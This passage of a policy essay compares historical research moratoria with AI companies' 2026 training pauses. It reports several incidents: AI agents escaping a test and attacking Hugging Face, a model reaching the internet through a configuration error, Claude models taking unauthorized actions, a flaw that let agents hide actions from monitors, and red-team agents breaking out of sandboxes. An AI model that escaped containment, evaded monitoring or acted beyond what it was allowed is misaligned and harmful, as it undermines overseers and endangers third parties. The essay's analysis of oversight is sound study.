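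They did roughly that. The biochemist Paul Berg, who had chaired the committee, helped organize a conference held at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, as *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recounts. The participants voted on a statement and agreed that most of the work should proceed with safeguards, but they did not claim to have shown that it was safe. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) says that few people, if any, thought the method was free from risk, and that estimates of the risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

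They decided to match containment to the estimated risk. For minimal-risk experiments, scientists had to wear lab coats and could not eat, drink or smoke in the laboratory. High-risk experiments needed air locks, exit showers and equipment to incinerate the exhaust air. Researchers also expected to breed bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, which Berg and colleagues thought would make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". A few kinds of work stayed on hold, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than 10 liters of a culture that could make harmful products.

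The halt therefore ended after seven months for most experiments but continued for the most dangerous ones. The Asilomar rules were a stopgap until governments had their own. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines modeled on the Asilomar rules, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*.

In its 2023 FAQs, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered Asilomar as proof that scientists had stopped before and that stopping had helped biotechnology. It wrote that the conference allowed experts to "prohibit certain experiments", but they could only ask colleagues to wait. The larger problem with the precedent is that the scientists at Asilomar resumed work under a much lower standard than FLI's. To show that recombinant DNA was safe beyond a reasonable doubt, they would have had to wait for studies of survival and infection that Berg and colleagues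 said nobody had done yet.

The people who judged whether the condition had been met were mostly those who wanted to do the experiments. They seem to have been right about the danger, since no disaster followed, but the public had little part in the decision. Some people objected, and in July 1976, just after NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. After studying the question for several months, a review board of local residents recommended letting the work proceed with extra precautions, and the council agreed in February 1977. This is a small but encouraging example of ordinary people giving informed consent to a technology that had frightened them.

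### Heritable gene editing since 2015

Forty years later, Berg and David Baltimore, another Asilomar organizer, helped to write conditions for gene editing that strongly resemble FLI's. Baltimore chaired the committee that organized an international summit in Washington in December 2015. The summit's conditions concerned germline editing, which changes eggs, sperm or embryos, so any resulting children can pass the changes on. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the committee called it irresponsible to use germline editing in patients "unless and until" scientists had resolved "the relevant safety and efficacy issues" and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The committee also wanted regulators to oversee any use.

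The committee handled several points better than FLI did ten years later. It applied the test to each proposed use, so society could accept editing to prevent a fatal disease and reject editing to make children taller. It asked for regular reviews and a permanent international forum. It also encouraged research on edited embryos as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy, so scientists could collect much of the evidence on safety without violating the conditions. Dean Ball feared that researchers would lose this opportunity under a prohibition on superintelligence.

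The committee did not say how anyone would recognize a societal consensus. It applied its own test once and concluded that no proposed use met the criteria, partly because many countries had laws against germline modification. That suggests one workable measure, since a regulator could at least require that most countries repeal their bans first.

Journalists and campaigners disagreed about what the committee had asked for. Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes* reported that it wanted neither a ban nor a moratorium. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, called the conclusion "inconclusive" in *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* and noted that the summit had not been designed to produce consensus among its participants. The organizers had nonetheless made consensus across society a condition.

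The second condition weakened soon afterward. In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies wrote that trials of heritable editing might be permissible for serious diseases, under strict oversight and when patients had no reasonable alternative. It asked for continuing public participation, but no longer for consensus. Critics noticed this change, which would allow trials to proceed without public agreement.

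In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. Neither of the 2015 conditions had been met, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) began by recalling the 2015 position. It called the experiment irresponsible, but also said it was time to define a responsible path toward clinical trials, and it did not make broad societal consensus a requirement for following that path.

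In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, Berg and 15 others tried to bring the requirement back. They proposed a moratorium with a fixed term of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. A country that wanted to go ahead would have to announce its plans, explain them, and determine that its own people broadly agreed. The group said that broad agreement meant neither unanimity nor a simple majority, and left national authorities to judge it. This standard is less precise than a referendum, but it is clear who applies it, and a government that misjudged the public could lose the next election.

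An international commission that reported in 2020 wanted "extensive societal dialogue" before any country approved heritable editing. This condition again requires a discussion but not a particular outcome. The organizers of the third summit, in London in 2023, said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". They cited a lack of safety standards and governance systems, and said public debate was important for deciding whether anyone should ever use the technology.

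Nobody has declared the 2015 conditions met. In May 2025 three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium, which suggests they did not expect the existing understanding to hold by itself. That year several American startups were raising money to work on embryo editing. US law is a stronger barrier to them than the summit statements, because Congress has used its annual spending laws since late 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for embryo-editing trials. Congress can renew that restriction whatever scientists or the public conclude.

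### Commercial whaling since 1982

Whaling is the clearest case of a halt that continued after scientists did what their governments had asked of them. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, in which each member government has one vote, voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The convention, as printed in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946), requires a three-quarters majority of the members voting for such a change, so the moratorium passed with one more vote than it needed.

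In the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, members promised to keep the whaling moratorium under review, "based upon the best scientific advice", and to assess its effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest". They also promised to consider other catch limits, but not to adopt any. The Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two reasons for the original vote, uncertain science and "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling", and better science could remove only the first.

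The commission's scientists then spent more than eight years on a method for setting safe catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure. In 1992 members accepted a draft, and the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992) reported that the ban might end the following April, but it did not. Philip Hammond, the chair of the scientific committee, resigned in 1993 because the commission would not act on the committee's work.

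The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted the final version as the completion of "the main scientific component", but reaffirmed that nobody should implement it until members had agreed on the rest of a larger scheme, with inspectors, observers and arrangements to keep total catches within the limits. Part of the members' reasoning was sound, because a safe limit is useless if whalers misreport their catches, and members had just learned that the Soviet Union had hidden a large share of its own. A regulator might reasonably raise the same objection to an AI company that had a good method of control but would not let anyone check whether the company used it.

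The negotiations over inspection lasted more than a decade. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (2000) still listed parts of the scheme as unfinished. The Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners’ meeting* (2002) reports that after a meeting in Monaco in February 2001, members still had to settle how many observers they needed, how to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay.

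In 2004 the chair of the International Whaling Commission proposed a full package, under which the moratorium would end on a set date and whaling would at first resume only in national waters. According to the Commission, some governments objected to the idea that adopting the scheme should end the moratorium. They had never seen the inspection system as a condition that, once met, would lead to whaling. The working group gave up in 2006.

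Lifting the whaling moratorium required three-quarters of the votes, but whaling's supporters usually could not win even a simple majority. In 2005 Japan proposed a scheme that would have lifted the moratorium, and it got 23 of the 39 votes it needed. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 September 2018* (2018), Japan's last proposal, in September 2018, got 27 votes in favour and 41 against when it needed 51, and part of it would have let a simple majority change catch limits in future. The three-quarters rule probably mattered most in 2006, when members voted 33 to 32 to declare the moratorium no longer necessary, which was far short of the majority needed to change the limits.

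Whaling resumed without the commission's permission. Under the convention, a government can avoid being bound by a decision by objecting to it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) is therefore wrong to state that every whaling nation agreed to the ban. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a belated objection, and resumed in 2006, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018). Japan had withdrawn its objection in the 1980s, so it had to leave the convention to resume.

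The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) complained, when it announced that Japan would leave the commission, that the commission had never properly considered changing the moratorium, despite the 1990 deadline. The complaint is partly fair. Members discussed changes for years and voted on some, but many had decided their positions on whaling before the scientists reported. After leaving, Japan (2020) said it would hunt only species that the commission's scientists considered abundant and would calculate its catches with the Revised Management Procedure, a safety method that the commission itself would not put into force.

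The moratorium on commercial whaling is still in place after 40 years. At the commission's 2026 meeting in Hobart, five governments sponsored a resolution that could have led to its end, but it was withdrawn on the last day, as Alberts (2026) reported in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*. The three-quarters voting rule also hinders opponents of whaling. At the same meeting, their proposed South Atlantic sanctuary fell four votes short, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. The next large change may come from Iceland, whose government is preparing a bill that could permanently end commercial whaling in its waters.

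### Nuclear power in Oregon since 1980

In November 1980, Oregon's voters approved a ballot measure that sets two conditions for a new nuclear power plant. Before the state's Energy Facility Siting Council can propose to approve a plant, it must confirm that the federal government has licensed a permanent repository for the plant's high-level waste. The state's voters must then approve the plant in a statewide election.

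Of the five sets of conditions, this one is the easiest to apply, because anyone can check whether a federal license exists and an election gives a definite result. The order also makes sense, since people vote on a particular plant at a particular site only after the technical question has been answered. FLI could have copied this arrangement almost directly by requiring a certificate from a safety regulator and then a vote on a particular system.

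Neither condition has been met since. Congress passed a law in 1982 requiring the government to start taking waste from power companies by 1998. Congress later chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site, over the state's objections. The Department of Energy applied for a license in 2008, but the Obama administration abandoned the project, and no federal agency has licensed a repository for this kind of waste. Oregon's only commercial nuclear plant, which predated the measure, stopped running in 1992. The measure remains state law, although legislators have proposed exceptions for small reactors.

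The drafters may not have minded a long wait. Opponents of nuclear power had good reason to like a condition that depended on a decision in Washington that no Oregon utility could speed up. But using another project's license as a test also has a weakness, because the license can be held up for unrelated reasons. Politicians stopped work on Yucca Mountain largely because of opposition in Nevada, which has nothing to do with whether a reactor in Oregon would be safe.

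Other states have ended similar restrictions without meeting the conditions for lifting them. Wisconsin also required a federal repository, but its legislature repealed the requirement in 2016, when there was still no repository. Montana required a public vote on new nuclear plants until its legislature removed that rule in 2021. Legislators can repeal even a precise condition if it is set in ordinary law.

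### The pause on virus funding, 2014 to 2017

The pause letter lists gain-of-function research among its precedents, and two halts fit. In January 2012, after two laboratories had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, about 40 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days so that they could explain its benefits and governments could review it. Sixty days proved too short, so they extended the pause until January 2013, when they announced that it had met its aims in countries that now had rules for the research.

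The US government imposed the second halt in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped funding new experiments that would probably make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. Officials said the pause would last until the government adopted a new policy on such research, following advice from a biosecurity board and public meetings at the National Academies.

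That condition was easy to meet because the government only had to finish writing a policy. A contractor assessed the risks and benefits, the board made its recommendations in 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after 38 months, when its parent department adopted a system for reviewing risky proposals. Under that system, reviewers had to ask whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

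The government replaced a general halt with a decision on each project, much as the scientists at Asilomar had done, so nobody had to find that the research as a whole was safe. Critics complained that the reviewers worked in secret. Ending the first pause had not settled whether the work was worth the risk, and that argument resumed after the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, again until officials had written a new policy.

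### What the five cases have in common

The table sets out the terms of each halt and what became of it.

| Halt | Condition for ending it | Who judged | Date in the terms | Was the technical condition enough? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Scientists in the field, then NIH | None | Yes | Most work resumed after 7 months; US guidelines followed after 23 |
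| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Safety resolved and broad societal consensus | Nobody named | None; regular reviews | No, and nobody has met it | Continues; one scientist ignored it in 2018 |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | None at first; later, a complete management scheme | Member governments, by three quarters | Review by 1990 | No | Continues after 40 years; three countries hunt commercially |
| Nuclear plants in Oregon, 1980 | Licensed waste repository and a statewide vote | Federal regulators and a state council, then voters | None | No, and nobody has met it | Continues after 46 years |
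| Virus research funding, 2014 | A new federal policy | The US government | None | Yes; the policy was the condition | Ended after 38 months; a new suspension began in 2025 |

In the two halts that ended, the people judging whether the conditions had been met expected the work to resume. Berg and his colleagues wanted to do the experiments, and NIH existed to fund research. In the whaling commission, many of those judging never wanted whaling to resume. This difference probably explains the outcomes better than the wording of the conditions does. "Adequate" containment is as vague as anything FLI wrote, yet the scientists at Asilomar decided within four days what it meant. The Oregon measure is far more precise and is still in force decades later.

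Both sides of the AI debate have a reason to care who certifies that FLI's conditions have been met. A panel of people who build frontier models might conclude fairly soon that a consensus exists, while a panel of people who think superintelligence is immoral might never do so, and each could defend its conclusion.

Dates had less effect on how these moratoria ended than one might expect. The whaling deadline of 1990 was only for a review, which did not have to lead to anything. The flu researchers set an actual end date in 2012 and then ignored it, although they did finish within a year. None of the halts in the table was set to end automatically on a given date, so the cases don't show whether such a date would work for AI. They show only that a promise to reconsider is much weaker.

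Both halts that ended did so on a technical or administrative condition alone. No halt that also required public consent has ended because people gave it. The public has not refused consent either, since Oregon's voters have never had a plant to vote on and no country has formally asked its people whether they accept heritable editing. In both cases, the technical condition alone would have kept the halt in place. The best evidence about public consent is the local decision in Cambridge, where residents looked at the question closely and said yes.

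None of the five moratoria ended because of a general finding that the work was safe. Scientists and officials resumed work by type of experiment or by individual project, with precautions for each. FLI's pause letter allowed for this approach. Under the 2025 statement, the prohibition would be lifted in a single act, and none of the five moratoria ended successfully that way.

### How far the comparison reaches

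Five cases are too few to support a rule, and they are not a random sample. Each is famous, partly because it lasted or caused a dispute, and people tend to forget halts that ended quietly after a few months. FLI picked recombinant DNA because that moratorium ended well. Someone who started with human cloning or chemical weapons, where few people expect a resumption, would draw different conclusions. Three of the five cases also depended mainly on American institutions.

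AI differs from all the earlier moratoria in the number of people who would have to cooperate. In 1974 the scientists who could do the riskiest experiments were few enough to attend one conference. The number of companies that can train a frontier model is also small for now, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability tends to fall as methods improve. A prohibition that begins with five or six companies might have to cover hundreds before anyone lifts it.

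A bigger difference is how fast AI changes. The whaling scientists could take eight years to work out a catch limit because whales changed little between 1986 and 1994. An AI safety test that took eight years to write would apply to models no longer in use. Even the 38 months that officials needed for a virus policy would span several generations of frontier models if development continued elsewhere.

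The commercial pressure to develop AI is also much greater. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet, so a delay held back no products. Japan left an international convention to keep whaling even though its whale meat consumption had fallen from around 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s to roughly 5,000, according to WAMC. A government that believed superintelligence would decide its economic and military future would have far more reason to leave an agreement restricting it.

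An exit from a prohibition on superintelligence would also do more harm than exits from earlier moratoria. Norway's hunters take several hundred minke whales in a typical year, but whale numbers elsewhere can still recover. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment put a few children at risk. These halts could lose some participants and still achieve most of their purpose, but a prohibition on superintelligence might fail completely if one developer built a system that nobody could control.

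## How did AI companies decide to resume after pausing in 2026?

No major AI company paused when FLI's open letter asked them to in 2023. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work over safety, and each decided for itself when to restart. In a post about OpenAI's first pause, quoted by SmarterX, Altman wrote, "We expect confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress." The test in 2026 was the confidence of the company doing the training. FLI's letter had also made confidence the test, but it didn't specify whose.

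### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of it and attacked the company Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI found early signs that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both as reasons for slowing down.

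Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI also spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to make its research environments harder to escape and to monitor more of what its models did.

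The largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI said it would first do smaller-scale training and tests to see how models behaved, check its safeguards, and "establish more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that a model acts as its developers intend. It didn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

OpenAI restarted the run ten days later, on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explained that the company's new safety and security requirements were by then in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

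That explanation doesn't quite match the condition OpenAI had set. New security requirements can make a model easier to contain, but they aren't evidence that it behaves well. OpenAI published some evidence of good behavior in the same post. In a simulation based on the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, though Astra might have behaved well because it recognized the simulation. OpenAI used the result to argue for releasing Astra and didn't connect it to the restart. The restarted run was for future versions of Astra, which nobody could test yet.

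Outsiders learned a good deal about what had gone wrong, but OpenAI decided when to resume training. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had its own incidents that summer, both asked METR to review what had happened. METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The government's role was small. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

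### OpenAI's September pause

On about 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The security requirements OpenAI described in August included network controls meant to prevent a single failure from giving a model such access. OpenAI had only "started implementing" the requirements then, so the model may have been running somewhere they weren't yet in place. Even so, the incident suggests that OpenAI was too confident in August about how well it could contain its models.

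OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, according to a September Associated Press report. The pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of how the pause ended. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

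This was a better test of confidence than a review of paperwork, because OpenAI tried hard to defeat its own defenses and repaired what failed. Outsiders could also check one result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and that its developers have since published a record of the flaw and released updated versions.

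However, OpenAI applied a fairly low standard to the results. According to The Tribune, OpenAI said it had found no way for agents to get online that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. That standard allows for routes that are difficult to use, and a more capable model would find more of them easy. The standard also depends on how well the monitors work. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

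OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, too late for anyone who thought the repairs inadequate to object beforehand.

### What Anthropic stopped in the summer

In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had taken unauthorized actions. It paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had also paused, for several weeks, the higher-risk environments in which unreleased models do reinforcement learning. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time Anthropic described the pauses in a blog post, except in some high-risk environments.

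The public learned of Anthropic's pause and most of its restart at the same time, so outsiders had no previously announced condition to hold the company to. Unlike pausing training, pausing evaluations also keeps a company from finding out what a new model can do. OpenAI dealt with a similar problem by moving its safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first.

Both companies paused only after something had gone wrong. Fortune reported that Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the summer pauses but asked for the next one to come "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events".

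### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said no incident had prompted the decision.

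Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain.

Anthropic's pause is the best structured of the company pauses, because Anthropic announced an expected end and said what would postpone it. But it didn't publish the standard it has to meet, so nobody outside the company will be able to tell in January whether it has met that standard.

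Outsiders also can't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a critic of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were only a cover, an employee would probably expose it.

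The critic at Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, where a false statement could have legal consequences. It said the purpose was to protect its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft. So the delay was probably real, but we can infer little from it about how demanding the standard is.

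### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next one

Amodei announced a second measure in the same essay. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research to make future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei intends the measure to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. He called the measure an experiment and recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days.

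The two-week waiting period ends automatically, unlike the moratoria on whaling or heritable gene editing. That makes it easy to apply, but it doesn't require Anthropic to learn anything about the model, which can start work on the fifteenth day even if nobody understands it.

The rule may not slow progress much either. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the previous one did. If they have to wait 14 days to use it, they can keep working with the old model. In that time they do work that would have taken about 11.7 days with the new model, so the wait delays them by a little over two days.

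| How much faster researchers work with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 2.3 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11.2 days | 72 days |

The rule therefore has the most effect when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is also when self-improvement would be most worrying. Even then, it can't delay each model by more than 14 days. Its main value may be to give staff some time to notice a problem before the new model is used to develop its successor.

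Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work. Many projects could be described as either safety or capabilities work, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Amodei thinks an outside evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches notes that he didn't say anyone would check the 14 days or publish a record of how staff used the model.

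### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made these decisions after giving up a stronger commitment. In 2023, Hubinger defended the company's responsible scaling policy as a pause with stated conditions. The policy committed Anthropic to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios reports that Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

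Anthropic said the new version separated its recommendations for the whole industry from what it could achieve on its own, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. A company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But Chris Painter, METR's policy director, took the change as a sign that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. The change came while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pressing Anthropic to roll back its safeguards, although the timing alone doesn't show that he caused it.

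Anthropic's old policy was supposed to end a pause once safety measures improved, but the new one could let the company resume just because a competitor had caught up, even if its own models were no safer than before. This is a serious weakness, because competitors are most likely to catch up during a pause.

Anthropic nonetheless paused some training in the summer and delayed its next model in the autumn. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. So a company can pause without having promised to. But if Anthropic had made a promise with conditions, outsiders would have known what to expect and had grounds to complain if the company broke it.

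### The conditions OpenAI proposes

During 2026, OpenAI began to describe conditions that every company should meet. In a paper published on 28 September, during its second pause, the company said that safety cases should be required before frontier training runs continue. Three days later, it resumed its own training after security tests and repairs. The tests and repairs would be useful evidence in a safety case, but a safety case must also argue that the evidence is sufficient.

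Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series. The limits could rise as human abilities grew and as "confidence in safety, security, and alignment techniques increases" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*).

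OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ".

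Perplexity would be easier to apply during training than FLI's prohibition, because developers can measure it while a model is still training but can't easily tell at that stage whether the model will outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It would be a poor measure on its own, though. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, and most of the training that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026 was reinforcement learning. A perplexity score also shows only when a model has reached a threshold, not whether going past it is safe.

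For the first threshold, OpenAI would base the decision on monitorability, which is roughly whether people can still follow what a model is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Monitorability is a sensible place to start because most other safeguards depend on somebody noticing when a model misbehaves.

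OpenAI's proposal resembles the pause letter more than the Superintelligence statement, since developers would proceed in steps and provide new evidence at each one. Altman also wrote that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, which is close to asking for public buy-in. But Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. FLI received much the same criticism in 2023, although OpenAI knows far more about its models than FLI did and could have suggested a number for the first limit.

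### Who judged, and when the public found out

In each pause, the company that stopped the work also set the condition for resuming and decided whether it had met that condition. The table lists the pauses in the order they began, as far as the companies have disclosed it.

| Pause | What prompted it | What had to come first | Length | When the public learned of the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
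| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release | Hugging Face attack; Astra's possible cyber abilities | Stronger research environments, wider monitoring | Two weeks | 18 August, after the pause |
| OpenAI: largest reinforcement-learning run | The same | More evidence on behavior, safeguards and alignment | Until 28 August | Four days later |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Three incidents of unauthorized actions | No condition announced beforehand | Several weeks for the training | After most of it had resumed |
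| OpenAI: its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | Confidence in additional safeguards | 11 days | 22 days later |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident | A higher standard of alignment and security | At least six weeks | Not yet restarted |

The public had no chance to challenge any of the four completed restarts in advance. The pauses were much shorter than the six months FLI asked for in 2023, and each company continued other work. OpenAI's customers could still use its products, and Anthropic released new models on 9 November while it was delaying its next one.

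The people who judged the conditions expected the work to resume, as they had at Asilomar. But the Asilomar scientists debated their rules with colleagues from many institutions and published the containment each experiment needed. OpenAI described its new controls in some detail but published much less about how it decided they were good enough.

### Should companies judge for themselves?

The companies have a reasonable case for making at least some of these decisions. They know their systems best and can respond faster than any government agency could. For example, under the rules OpenAI announced in August, a sign that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary triggers an urgent alert. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

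The pauses also had downsides for the companies, which makes it less likely that they were only for show. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing needed just to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI said the September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

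Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a full pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian governments might build powerful AI first. He thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the argument for continuing with numbers. If a company thinks things have about an 80% chance of going well when it leads, but only 60% when a rival does, stopping alone makes the world more dangerous.

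But every company can reason this way. If five companies each believe they are more careful than the other four, all five will continue, though at most one can be right. They would also all be accepting a 20% chance of disaster, far above any limit a regulator in another dangerous industry would allow.

Critics doubt that the companies can judge themselves fairly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic concludes that it can't build AI safely, but he found no explanation of why Amodei believes it can, or of how Anthropic would find out if it couldn't. This is the most important criticism, because a promise to stop does little good if the company would miss the evidence. OpenAI's experience in September shows that a company can sincerely believe its defenses have improved and still overlook a way out.

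The critic at Tech Trenches is more suspicious of Anthropic's motives and points out that its safety announcements keep coming close to product launches and financing events. Anthropic's shares rose on the morning of the November announcement, but the critic concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day and that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate. Large AI companies announce products and raise money so often that some safety announcements were bound to come close to these events by chance.

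Neither company claims its own judgment should always be enough. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Business Standard notes that there is still no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor.

The companies' best argument, that they can act quickly, applies much more to stopping than to restarting. A company may have to stop a dangerous run within minutes, and it shouldn't need anyone's permission to do so. It can usually wait a few days to restart while somebody else checks the repairs. Waiting for that check would have extended an 11-day pause to two or three weeks, which would have hurt OpenAI commercially but given METR and Redwood time to verify that the fixes worked.

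## Who could certify that the conditions are met?

Outside reviewers can protect the public only if somebody has the power to make a company wait for them. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have drafted bills that would create this power. But the two bills that would ban superintelligence don't give anyone the job of deciding when the ban should end.

### The American bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a charter from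 the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

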